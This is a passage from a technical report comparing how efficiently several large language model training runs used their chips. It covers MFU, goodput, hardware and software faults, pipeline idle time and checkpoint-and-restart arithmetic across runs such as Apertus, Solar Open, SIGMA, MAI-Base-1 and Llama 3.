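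Neither figure accounts for how slowly the job ran even when nothing interrupted it. Reflection reached a steady 21% after a good deal of tuning, compared with 30 to 40% for experienced teams training sparse models. In one case, the code for a minor operation took up so many of the chip's processor blocks that data exchange had to wait. Switching to another version cut the time per step by 10%.

MFU fell further in midtraining, to 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of 512,000. Part of that fall comes from how Reflection counts FLOPs. Its count leaves out attention, which makes up a much larger share of the computation for long texts, so 7.7% understates the useful work the chips were doing.

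### Apertus and the faults of a shared supercomputer

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The team trained the larger Apertus model, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens over about three months in 2025. They used 2,048 to 4,096 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. The chips are part of Alps, a supercomputer also used for climate research and other sciences. Nobody had trained a language model of this size on Alps before.

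Once the job was running well, its speed was respectable. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs and a total of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the model, which imply an MFU of about 33%. Meta reported 41% for its much larger dense model on H100s. Alps caps each chip's power too low for the chip to reach its specified peak, so 33% somewhat understates how well the team used the available hardware.

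Training reached a steady speed only after months of repairs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) compares the throughput of the 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs before and after the main repairs. In the early runs, the speed swung widely and the job restarted often. After the repairs, the speed varied only in small, predictable dips when the software saved a checkpoint or cleared unused memory.

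Storage caused much of the early trouble. Thousands of processes were reading training data from a disk system shared with other scientists, so training slowed down whenever someone else's job used the disks heavily. The engineers moved the data to solid-state drives and left the checkpoints on disks, which handle long, continuous writes well. The problems seemed solved but came back when the team trained its smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. That model processes text much faster, so it needed more data per second even though it ran on fewer machines.

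The other main cause was a bug in an NVIDIA driver feature that automatically moved frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. The bug flooded some CPU cores with interrupt signals, and training slowed unpredictably whenever the job's processes ran on those cores. Engineers turned the feature off until NVIDIA fixed the bug.

Several other faults crashed the job outright:

- A bug in the Linux kernel, which the GPU driver could trigger, brought down whole machines. Linux developers had patched it in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it.
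- The operating system stored copies of files in GPU memory and did not reliably clear them out, so training ran out of memory. CSCS now checks that at least 90% of a machine's GPU memory is free before a job may use it.
- NVIDIA's runtime compiler, which prepares code for the GPU as a job starts, occasionally crashed. On a few machines this was a nuisance, but with thousands of processes starting at once it made a failed start almost certain.

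At large scale, data exchange over the network slowed sharply as the number of machines grew. The engineers worked with the network's maker, HPE, to find out why. Small control messages were in the same traffic class as bulk data and were getting stuck behind it. Giving them their own class removed the delay. After this and other changes, the team kept 80% of its per-chip efficiency when it went from 32 to 4,096 GPUs with the total batch size unchanged.

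The amount of computation these faults wasted is harder to estimate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours, but that total excludes failures, downtime and the early performance problems. Dividing the model's FLOP by that total gives 32% of peak, which is close to the MFU and doesn't measure goodput.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also estimate that, with a working production setup, the model would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. Training alone would take 59 days at 723 tokens per second per GPU. The team was therefore allowing for a goodput of about 65% and a delivered utilization of 21%, even after all the repairs.

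### The same team's second attempt

The Apertus team had more experience when it trained its second model, on almost the same machine as the first. The team continued training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, adding images and audio. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report an MFU of 20 to 33% for this model on up to 2,048 GPUs. After tuning on 1,024 GPUs, the job ran about as fast as the first model's had, even though its texts were twice as long and its vocabulary was larger.

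Goodput does not seem to have improved much. The three main stages took 734 hours in total, which works out to about 370 tokens per second per GPU, or a delivered utilization of roughly 17%. According to Xu and colleagues, job starts, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures brought the effective rate about 30% below the running speed. The team had allowed for a similar loss for the first model.

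In the logs, those 734 hours consist of 101 separate stretches, averaging about seven hours each. Some of the breaks came from scheduling rather than failures. Alps allocates machines for limited periods, and for about two weeks another project needed the entire supercomputer during the day, so the Apertus team trained at night and on weekends. An experienced team in the same position would also have lost much of this time.

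Experience did help the engineers find faults faster. At one point throughput fell about tenfold on 256 machines, but only when the job had restarted from a checkpoint. A similar problem had occurred in the first campaign, and diagnosing it helped CSCS trace this one to a limit in the network software. For runs on more than 256 machines, the team could switch on a fix that HPE had already made during the first campaign.

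The team still ran into an unexpected storage problem. To avoid the deletion rules on the fast drives, the developers first put their data on disks with automatic backup. The backups added so much activity that training speed became erratic again, so the developers moved the data back to solid-state drives.

### Solar Open and the cost of untuned software

Upstage trained Solar Open, a sparse model with 102 billion parameters (12 billion active), on 480 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. A large run uses about a thousand or more, so this run is only a partial test of a first-time team. It is still useful because the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists the gain from each repair.

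Upstage's untuned software processed 4,000 tokens per second per GPU. Counting 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 12 to 13% of the chips' 16-bit peak, depending on the peak figure used. The finished version reached 7,200 tokens per second per GPU, or 21 to 23%. Without interruptions, training on 19.7 trillion tokens would have taken 119 days at the first speed and 66 at the second. Solar Open used some 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, so comparing it with the 16-bit peak slightly overstates its utilization. Even so, its final utilization is very close to Beam's steady 21%.

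Upstage's most valuable repair recovered throughput it had lost when it went from 16 machines to 60. Throughput per GPU had fallen 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, because the software divided the model across the whole cluster, and the machines spent more time exchanging data as the cluster grew. Engineers rearranged the 60 machines into six groups of ten, each with a complete copy of the model. Most of the traffic then stayed inside a group, and throughput recovered to 5,400.

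Two other gains came from mistakes in the code. In the router, the software switched to slower 32-bit numbers for one delicate operation and never switched back, so later calculations also ran in the slow format. Correcting this made training 13.7% faster. The software was also rearranging data for a way of splitting up the experts that Upstage was not using, and skipping that step brought another 14.5%. (The gains that Upstage lists multiply to a factor of 2.0, while throughput rose by a factor of 1.8, so the company probably measured some of them separately.)

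Upstage also had difficulties because it used a new chip, the B200, soon after its release. One of the programming tools it needed did not yet support the B200's software, so engineers had to patch the tool by hand. A later PyTorch update solved this problem and added 8-bit arithmetic, and the two changes together raised throughput by 11.3%.

Upstage's training job initially took more than eight hours to start, because every process tried to read the whole dataset before picking out its own share. This delay does not appear in any MFU figure. When Upstage had each process open only the files it needed, the job started in about eight minutes.

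A job that is slow to start loses far more time if it fails often. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes another run on 480 GPUs, by an open-source project, that had hardware problems almost every week. One eight-hour restart a week would have taken up about 5% of Upstage's time. Upstage's job would usually have crashed before it finished loading if it had failed as often as Beam's.

### Aurora's results in brief

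Intel's engineers trained mainly sparse models on Aurora, a US government supercomputer with Intel GPUs, and had to write much of the software themselves. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes two full runs on 4 trillion tokens, one of a 1-billion-parameter dense model and one of a 7-billion-parameter sparse model. Each run used 3,072 GPU tiles. Each Intel GPU has two tiles, which software treats as separate devices. The team trained its larger models on only 100 billion tokens each, to show that the software could handle them.

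The largest model, with 220 billion parameters, kept about 90% of its efficiency when the team went from 384 tiles to 12,288. This is good scaling, but the figure only compares the software's speed with its own speed on fewer tiles, so slow software can score as well as fast software. Without an MFU or a failure count, Aurora cannot be ranked against the other runs.

The tests do show that ready-made code can be slow. Intel began with a public implementation of the experts from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rewriting it sped up training by factors of 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the model. The engineers also found it faster to send every token to every GPU in a group than to send each token only where it was needed. This sent more data than necessary, but in a regular pattern that Intel's communication library handled better.

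Some of Aurora's problems closely resemble those on other machines. The job could hang when all its processes loaded the model from storage at once, so the engineers had it read the model once and share the data over the network. They kept spare machines ready to replace failed ones. They also kept two checkpoints and overwrote the older one at each save, in case the job crashed while saving.

### An older run with the same troubles

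Meta, now among the most experienced developers, struggled with its early attempt at a very large language model in 2022. *OPT* (2022) describes training a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 A100 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by Meta's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run and tested the machines to find the faulty ones. They replaced more than 100 machines in total, in a cluster that needed about 124 at a time, with eight GPUs in each.

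Meta's total of about 105 restarts is almost the same as the 103 for Reflection's Beam, but Beam used more than twice as many GPU-hours. Reflection's chips therefore ran roughly twice as long between failures, even though their design was much newer and less proven. Reflection's median recovery took under ten minutes, while Meta's staff often had to diagnose the problem by hand.

Meta also lost work because its model's error sometimes rose sharply instead of falling, a problem that Beam largely avoided. The team then had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with smaller adjustments to the parameters. This wasted all the steps since that checkpoint, although every chip had been working properly. Reflection reports no instability from its choice of number formats in the final layer, and the failures it describes come mainly from hardware and supporting software.

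K2's developers dealt with failures more simply. They kept four spare machines for the 60 in use, and when a machine failed, they swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. They therefore paid for about 7% more machines than the training needed.

### What the runs have in common

The table compares the runs for which published figures allow an estimate. An asterisk marks a calculated value.

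| Run | Chips | MFU while running | Goodput | Delivered utilization | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, whole run | 6,144 GB300 | 18% | 77% | 14%* | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam, last 3.4 days | 6,144 GB300 | 18%* | 92% | 16%* | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Apertus 70B, planning estimate | 4,096 GH200 | 33%* | 65%* | 21%* | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, main stages | 2,048 GH200 | 20–33% | about 70% | 17%* | Xu and colleagues |
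| Solar Open, after tuning | 480 B200 | 21–23%* | – | – | *Solar Open Technical Report* |

A dense model on a well-known generation of chips had the highest MFU, and the two sparse models on new chips both reached a little over 20%. This pattern fits the differences among experienced teams, so the table does not show that the Swiss team was better at its work than Reflection or Upstage. Goodput depends less on the type of model, and Reflection did better on that measure, particularly after its relaunch.

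Most of the faults reported in the recent runs were in drivers, communication libraries, storage and networks, rather than in the model itself. Teams usually get these components from suppliers and assume they will work. In several cases, someone had already solved the problem or was about to. Apertus hit a three-year-old kernel bug, and the fix for Reflection's network library came one version later. Upstage notes that PyTorch's developers have since dealt with some of the issues it had to work around. A team starting today would avoid many of these faults, although new chips and software versions will bring others.

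Testing on a few machines would have missed many of the faults. The compiler crash on Alps was rare in small jobs, and Upstage's communication problem got worse as the cluster grew. Reflection tested at reduced scale before launching but still needed most of the run to make its fixes.

These are also the runs that succeeded. Companies have little reason to write a technical report about a model they abandoned, so the typical first attempt may well go worse than these.

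The timing of repairs affects a run's cost as much as their quality does. Reflection had finished 80% of its steps at a goodput of about 73% before it relaunched. If it had been able to relaunch with the same fixes after the first 20%, it would have shortened the run by about 2.6 days and saved nearly 400,000 GPU-hours.

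## Why does a running job use so little of its chips, and what does tuning recover?

Reflection's relaunch dealt with the problems that had stopped Beam, but the job still used only 21% of its chips' peak throughput, even when it had no restart to recover from. Every large run loses computation this way with nothing broken, because chips wait for data, instructions and one another, and repeat some work to save memory.

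### Memory and small matrices

A chip can only multiply numbers it has fetched from memory, and fetching is usually slower than multiplying. GPUs of the H100's generation reach 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers but read only about 3.4 trillion bytes per second, so they need about 290 operations per byte to run at full speed. Adding two lists of numbers takes one operation for every six bytes moved (two numbers in, one out), so it runs at less than 0.1% of peak. Engineers call such operations memory-bound, and a language model has many of them between its matrix multiplications.

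A large matrix multiplication avoids the problem because the chip uses each parameter for many tokens. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of operations per byte equals the number of tokens processed together. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, each of DeepSeek-V3's experts handles only about 128 tokens at a time, while thousands are needed to reach full speed. At 128 operations per byte, the multiplication can reach at most about 44% of peak on these chips.

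Engineers reduce memory traffic by fusing operations, so that one kernel performs several steps before writing anything back. Even after tuning, choosing experts and sorting tokens by expert, which dense models don't need, added about 9% to the time per layer in NVIDIA's tests.

### Launch delays

The CPU launches every kernel, which takes several microseconds each time. While the GPU runs a large matrix multiplication, the CPU has time to queue the next few kernels. Small kernels finish before the next one is ready, so the GPU sits idle between them. These gaps take up a larger share of the running time on faster chips, and 8-bit training adds kernels that convert numbers between formats.

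One remedy is a CUDA graph, a recording of many kernel launches that the GPU can replay with very little CPU work. The recording requires fixed array sizes, but the number of tokens a router sends to each expert changes from step to step. So on GB200s, NVIDIA's engineers recorded the attention layers and the router but not the experts.

### Traffic between chips

Data transfers slow a job whenever the software can't overlap them with calculation, and expert traffic is especially hard to overlap. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 sparse layers, each with two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for a total of 232. If each exchange moves 200 megabytes over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, it takes 4 milliseconds, and all 232 together take almost a second.

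Better code for exchanging data between chips helps most where the links are slow. With 64 H100s, NVIDIA's code cut the time to send tokens to their experts from 9.2 to 4.6 milliseconds. With 64 GB200s in one rack, the standard code already took only 0.9 milliseconds, and NVIDIA's code reduced that to 0.7.

NVIDIA overlapped most of the remaining H100 traffic with computation by working on two pieces of the batch at once, so that the chips calculate on one piece while tokens from the other are in transit. This reduced the time spent waiting for expert traffic from 30–40% of each step to under 5%. However, the exchange code occupies 20 of an H100's 132 processor blocks and makes matrix multiplication roughly 20% less efficient.

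### Idle time in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into slices called stages. The software splits the batch into micro-batches and sends them through the stages one after another. The later stages are idle until the first micro-batch reaches them, and the earlier ones run out of work before the last micro-batch is through.

Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage needs one unit of time per micro-batch. The first micro-batch leaves the last stage after p units, and the other m − 1 follow at intervals of one unit. The whole pass takes m + p − 1 units. Each stage works for m of those and is idle for the other p − 1, so:

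idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

The backward pass goes through the stages in reverse, with the same idle share. With eight stages, the chips are idle 47% of the time with eight micro-batches, 18% with 32, and 5% with 128.

Adding chips therefore lowers MFU if the batch stays the same size. A team that runs four times as many copies of the model gives each copy a quarter of the micro-batches, which in this example raises the idle share from 5% to 18%. The same effect probably explains part of the fall in MFU in ByteDance's MegaScale tests. A larger batch would bring the idle share back down, but it would also change how the model learns.

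Engineers can instead give each group of chips several thin slices of the model. With v slices per group, the pipeline fills v times as fast and the idle share becomes (p − 1) / (vm + p − 1). For eight stages (p) and 32 micro-batches (m), using two slices per group reduces the idle share from 18% to 10%, but it requires more transfers between stages.

The formula assumes that every stage takes equally long, which is hard to arrange because the last stage must also score every word in the vocabulary and calculate the error. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance job with nine layers per stage, where this extra work took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer. Moving layers away from the last stage made the job 9.9% faster, but that stage's forward pass still took 1.55 times as long as the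 others' because a layer can't be divided between stages.

### Recomputation

Recomputation can save a lot of memory. NVIDIA put the stored results of the forward pass at 131 gigabytes per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 in one 256-GPU layout, more than the parameters and the optimizer's data combined. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

The crude solution is to repeat the whole forward pass, which adds a third to the computation. If the chips work at the same speed as before, MFU falls by a quarter. In a sparse model, the repeated pass also sends every token to its experts again.

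A more careful team recomputes only the steps that use a lot of memory but little computation. NVIDIA freed 42 gigabytes per GPU this way with less than 5% extra computation. Another option is to store results in the CPU's memory, which saved 10% of GPU memory in a DeepSeek-V3 test and made training 1.6% slower. Using the freed memory can more than make up for the lost speed. For Qwen3-235B, it allowed NVIDIA's engineers to stop splitting matrices across pairs of GPUs, and throughput rose by 15%.

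### Stragglers without faulty chips

Lin and colleagues estimated how much computation ByteDance was losing to stragglers. They took records of 3,079 jobs on 128 or more GPUs from the first five months of 2024 and simulated how fast each job would have run if all comparable operations had taken equally long. Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. The study leaves out many jobs, including those that kept failing, so the real loss may be larger.

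Bad machines were rarely the main cause. The slowest 3% of GPUs accounted for most of the delay in only 1.7% of affected jobs, although those jobs ran at about a third of their proper speed. More often, the software had divided the work unevenly. An overloaded last pipeline stage explained most of the slowdown in 39.3% of jobs.

Uneven text lengths were another common cause. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens combined. The other chips must wait for those that receive long texts. When Lin and colleagues redistributed the texts in a test job to even out the work, throughput rose by 23.9%.

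Python, the language most training software uses, occasionally pauses a program to clear unused objects from memory, which can take hundreds of milliseconds. Each process pauses at a different moment, and the whole job waits every time. ByteDance's engineers made all processes pause together once every 500 steps, which made a job with 128 copies of the model 12.6% faster.

Data loading can hold up a job in the same way. The software normally fetches the next batch while the chips work on the current one, so loading slows the job only when fetching takes longer than calculating. ByteDance's training data came over a separate, slower network, and congestion or time-outs there delayed the start of some steps.

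Most of the slowdowns were steady, with a typical step about as slow as the job as a whole. They are easy to miss because a first-time team would see a constant speed and no error messages, and might reasonably conclude that this was its model's normal speed. ByteDance's larger jobs did not slow down more than its smaller ones, possibly because the on-call engineers watched and tuned them more closely.

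### Choices that depend on one another

Some of these fixes are settings in public software such as Megatron-LM, which can schedule Python's memory clearing and recompute selected operations. But even a simple setting may need judgement. ByteDance leaves scheduled clearing off by default because the right interval varies by job, and a job that clears memory too rarely can run out and crash.

Decisions that affect each other need the most expertise. In NVIDIA's settings for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, for example, storing results in 8-bit numbers freed the memory needed for the buffers that let the chips calculate while tokens were in transit.

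The same model needed a different plan on GB200s. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so the model needed only four pipeline stages instead of eight. All the experts were in one rack, so the engineers could concentrate on launch delays. A team that copied the H100 settings would have worked on expert traffic, which was no longer the main bottleneck.

NVIDIA recommends finding layouts that fit in memory, choosing the one with the least communication, and then measuring where the time goes. Each fix can change the result of an earlier step, so engineers repeat the cycle. They need skill to read the measurements and judge which change to try next. Someone also has to decide how large a batch the model can learn from, how to divide the layers, and which results to recompute.

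### Twelve weeks of tuning SIGMA

Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) gives an unusually detailed record of this work. The team trained a sparse model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, on 2,048 "early-life" accelerators, chips so new that their software was still changing quickly. In 12 weeks, engineers raised the job's peak MFU from 10.43% to 21.08%. The step-by-step figures start slightly lower:

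| Change | MFU afterwards | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9.86% | – |
| Faster attention code | 10.34% | 5% |
| Larger batch, in two steps | 13.57% | 31% |
| Several fused operations and faster memory copying | 13.82% | 2% |
| One layer moved from the last pipeline stage to the first | 16.04% | 16% |
| One layer removed from the model, and token sorting fused | 18.78% | 17% |
| Two slices per pipeline stage, with selective recomputation | 20.41% | 9% |
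| Better choice of layers to recompute | 21.08% | 3% |

Most of the improvement came from filling and balancing the eight-stage pipeline. Doubling the batch raised MFU from 10.34% to 13.04%, which matches the formula for idle time if each copy of the model had about ten micro-batches before the change. With the same assumption, the formula predicts a 3.6% gain from the second, smaller increase in batch size, and the engineers measured 4.1%.

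The layer changes follow the pattern ByteDance found. The model began with 64 layers, eight per stage, and the last stage was overloaded. Moving one layer from the last stage to the first left the first with nine. The team then removed a layer from the model, so that no stage had more than eight. It could do this only because the model's design was not yet fixed. Shortening the slowest stage from nine layers to eight could speed up the job by up to 12.5%, which is most of the 17% in the table.

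To limit the number of full-scale tests, Microsoft Research first tried different layouts on 16 accelerators and ruled out the ones that suited the hardware badly. It then tested only the most promising settings on the large cluster, where bigger micro-batches improved performance by up to 30% when memory allowed.

The MFU figures in the table are peaks. At first, the job's throughput averaged 85.46% of its peak and at times fell to 29%. The team traced this to two "stragglers", Python's garbage collection and the operating system's clearing of cached files, rather than to slow chips. Earlier work had left the cached files in memory, and when a job restarted on those machines, the operating system cleared them at unpredictable moments.

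Scheduling Python's memory clearing and emptying the caches before each start raised average throughput to 98.11% of the peak, so the same chips did 15% more training. The engineers learned of both problems only when a language model helped identify them. ByteDance had written a fix for Python's pauses in 2023, and Megatron-LM, the basis of SIGMA's software, already had a setting for it.

### MAI-Base-1: from 18% to 22%, then down to 16%

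Microsoft AI, Microsoft's model-building division, had to repeat its tuning each time it changed its model. *MAI-Thinking-1*, its June 2026 report, traces the design of MAI-Base-1 through several versions. MAI-Base-1 is a sparse model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. The report calculates MFU from the GB200's 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, although the training also used 8-bit arithmetic. Its FLOP count includes attention but not recomputation.

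The first version on GB200s had 23 billion active parameters and ran on 4,096 GPUs. It started at 18% MFU, and four changes helped to raise that to 22%:

- Direct network access made training 1.1 times as fast. Network cards could now read from and write to GPU memory without going through the CPU's memory, so more of the data exchange took place during calculation.
- A custom attention kernel gave 1.06×. Microsoft AI requires two identical runs to produce exactly the same model, and the existing attention code was slow on GB200s when it had to guarantee this.
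- Optimizer sharding gave 1.03×. Each GPU stored only part of the optimizer's data and of the gradients (the calculated effects of each parameter on the error). This freed enough memory to switch off some recomputation.
- A new kernel for preparing the experts' input gave another 1.03×. The old one had used 10% of the available memory bandwidth, and the new one used about 80%.

The gains multiply to 1.24×, which accounts for the whole rise. Speeding up a single kernel may matter little. The new kernel in the last item was about eight times as fast as the old one, but the old one had taken up only around 3% of each step.

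The next version stopped limiting how many tokens each expert could accept. The chips no longer had to pad unused places, but they did have to share changing token counts, so MFU stayed at about 22%. In a larger redesign, Microsoft AI then raised the number of experts from 192 to 512, sent each token to eight of them instead of four, and compressed the data before sending it. It also doubled the number of GPUs to 8,192. The experts' matrices became smaller, launch delays mattered more, and MFU fell to about 16%.

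Tuning brought utilization back to 20%. Newly available attention code, from a library that others had written, gave a 1.14× improvement and accounted for over half of the recovery. The rest came mainly from reducing the CPU's work and grouping small operations.

Memory became the constraint when the model grew to its final size. At first the GPUs also divided up the parameters and had to gather them again during the backward pass, so they spent that pass waiting for data. Moving intermediate results to the CPU's memory let the GPUs stop dividing the parameters, and the final design reached an MFU of about 20%. Microsoft AI had made more than 20 such improvements since moving to GB200s, but its final MFU was slightly lower than it had been two versions earlier.

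### Why Microsoft AI accepted a lower MFU

MFU does not measure how much a model learns from its training computation. Microsoft AI tracks learning separately, as an "efficiency gain": the computation that a baseline model would need to match a new design, divided by the computation the new design used. Compared with the first GB200 version, the gain was 1.40 for the second version and 1.69 after the redesign. (Other changes to the model and its training contributed to both figures.)

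Multiplying the efficiency gain by relative MFU gives a rough estimate of how much the model learned per GPU-hour. The second version scores 1.40, because its MFU was unchanged. The redesign scores 1.69 × 16/22 = 1.23 before tuning and 1.69 × 20/22 = 1.54 after it. The untuned redesign therefore learned less per GPU-hour than the version it replaced, so a team that could not tune its software would have done better to keep the older model. With tuning, the redesign learned about 10% more per GPU-hour than that model.

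Microsoft AI first compares designs by FLOP because established designs have benefited from years of software improvements. A new design almost always looks slow at first, so judging by training time would favour designs that engineers had already optimized. Counting FLOP shows how a new design would compare with an established one if engineers had optimized both equally.

Microsoft AI still made some choices based on training time. In tests on small models, a layout that alternates sparse and dense layers would have needed 3% more computation than one with experts in every layer to reach the same quality, but only 82% of the time, so Microsoft AI kept the alternating layout. If computation were limited, the layout with experts in every layer might be the better choice.

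Exact reproducibility also lowers MFU. Microsoft AI turned off a feature that speeds up calculations inside the network switches, to guarantee that the chips always add numbers in the same order. This lets engineers repeat steps after a restart and check that the results are identical.

### The final run

MAI-Base-1's pretraining on 30 trillion tokens reached 90.0% goodput with 51 hours of overhead, which implies a run of about 510 hours, or 21 days. The largest part of the overhead, 18 hours, was lost because the job ran more slowly than it should have. Microsoft AI attributes this to checkpoints, network trouble, memory pressure and changes in the hardware's condition. Stops and restarts took another 14 hours, and repeated steps took 6.5.

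Reflection would count those 18 hours in MFU, so the 90% is not directly comparable with Beam's 77%. By Microsoft AI's definition, Beam's goodput would be about 66%, which is its delivered utilization of 14% divided by its steady MFU of 21%. MAI-Base-1's delivered utilization was about 18%, or closer to 17% without attention, which Reflection leaves out of its count.

The two models trained at nearly the same speed when nothing interfered. MAI-Base-1's 20% is about 500 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, and Beam's 21% of a slightly lower peak is about 470 trillion. Microsoft AI had its own training software and had already trained a smaller model on 30 trillion tokens, so inexperience probably doesn't explain its 20%. The 30 to 40% standard suggested earlier for newcomers rests largely on benchmarks and may be too high for a real run of this kind on these chips. Beam's steady MFU is therefore weak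 evidence of inexperience, though its goodput was clearly worse than MAI-Base-1's.

Microsoft AI has since pretrained the successor, MAI-Base-2, at twice the scale, using 16,000 GB200s for 38 days, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

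## How do hardware failures turn into lost time?

Large training jobs go down often, and even a well-tuned job makes no progress until it restarts. A team has little control over how often its hardware breaks, but it chooses how often to save the job's progress and how to restart it.

### Why larger jobs stop more often

Suppose that a chip, together with its share of the surrounding machine and network, fails once every m hours on average. Among N chips, failures come N times as often, and each one normally stops the whole job:

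average time between failures = m / N

The rule assumes that parts fail independently, so it doesn't cover a power cut that takes down the whole cluster. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, illustrates it with network links. Even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour. (Five years is about 44,000 hours, and dividing by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.)

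In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) checked the rule against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. The records covered 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. That is a 145-fold drop, compared with the 128-fold drop the rule predicts for 128 times as many GPUs. They project 1.8 hours between failures for jobs on 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes for jobs on 131,072.

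The projections come from a failure rate of 6.5 per thousand machine-days, calculated over all jobs on more than 128 GPUs. At that rate, a 1,024-GPU job would fail about every 29 hours, not every 7.9. Extrapolating from the 7.9 hours would give only half an hour at 16,384 GPUs. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one value of m. The value also drifts over time. Over a year, the larger cluster's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand machine-days, as driver bugs and bad network links came and went.

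Doubling the number of GPUs in a job doubles both the number of failures and the number of GPUs that sit idle after each failure. If stops last equally long, the GPU-hours lost per day grow with the square of the job's size.

### Llama 3's interruption log

Meta published the best-known record of failures in a single run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100s. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or once every 3.1 hours. The 2.78 hours given in some papers also counts 47 planned stops. By the rule above, m was about 51,000 hours, or almost six years between failures for a single GPU.

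| Cause of unexpected stop | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned machine maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other parts of the machine | 21 | 5% |
| Communication time-outs, cause unknown | 7 | 2% |

Meta reports a GPU share of 58.7% in its text. This differs from the share calculated from the counts in its table because the table lists 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35%. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the misprint.

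Despite these stops, Meta reports an effective training time (useful training time divided by elapsed time) above 90%. The job therefore lost less than 17 minutes on average to each of its 466 stops, including repeated work. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Two years earlier, on a sixteenth as many GPUs, Meta's staff had restarted OPT's training by hand at least 35 times in two months.

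### The arithmetic of a failure

The lost time consists of pauses to save checkpoints, steps repeated after a failure, and the restart, which lasts from the failure to the first new step.

Call the pause for each checkpoint c, the interval between checkpoints T, the average time between failures M and the restart time R. Saving takes c out of every T. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The restart costs R, also once every M. To a first approximation, the losses add up:

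share of time lost ≈ c / T + T / (2M) + R / M

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, which gives the Young–Daly formula:

best interval = √(2 × c × M)

In this illustrative example, two teams run the same job, which fails every five hours. Beam failed about as often and had 103 recoveries.

| | Prepared team | Unprepared team |
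|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 minute, every 30 minutes | 5 minutes, every 2 hours |
| Restart | 10 minutes | 90 minutes, by hand |
| Lost to saving | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Lost to repeated steps | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Lost to restarts | 3.3% | 30.0% |
| Goodput | about 88% | about 46% |

The unprepared team needs almost twice as many GPU-hours for the same model, although its chips are just as fast and reliable. Its best checkpoint interval would be 55 minutes, but switching to that would raise goodput only to about 52%. Cutting the restart time to 10 minutes without changing the checkpoint interval would raise goodput to about 72%.

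The 46% is rough, because the approximation works only when the time lost to each failure is much shorter than the time between failures. Here the unprepared team loses two and a half hours to each failure, and failures come every five hours. If the five hours count only the time the job is running, so that nothing fails during a restart, the unprepared team keeps about 58% of its time. The prepared team stays near 88% either way.

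The same habits do much less harm on a smaller job. If a job on 6,000 chips fails every five hours, a job on 1,000 chips would fail every 30 hours, and the unprepared team would keep about 87% of its time. A team could therefore complete several runs on 1,000 chips without learning that its procedures would fail badly on 6,000.

### Finding the fault quickly

A failed GPU often produces an error message that identifies the machine. Hangs like those in Beam's run are harder to diagnose because the logs show nothing until PyTorch's timer runs out, after about 10 minutes by default.

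ByteDance built ByteRobust to shorten this wait. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that it checks each machine's operating system every 2 seconds, its GPUs every 10 and its network every 30. When a run hangs, ByteRobust records what every process is doing. Processes on healthy machines are mostly doing the same thing, so the ones that differ help identify the group of machines that contains the fault.

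ByteRobust then removes the whole group, usually about eight machines of which only one or two are faulty, and restarts the job. Engineers look for the faulty machines afterwards. In one case they needed several days of testing to find two defective machines among six, while training continued without them.

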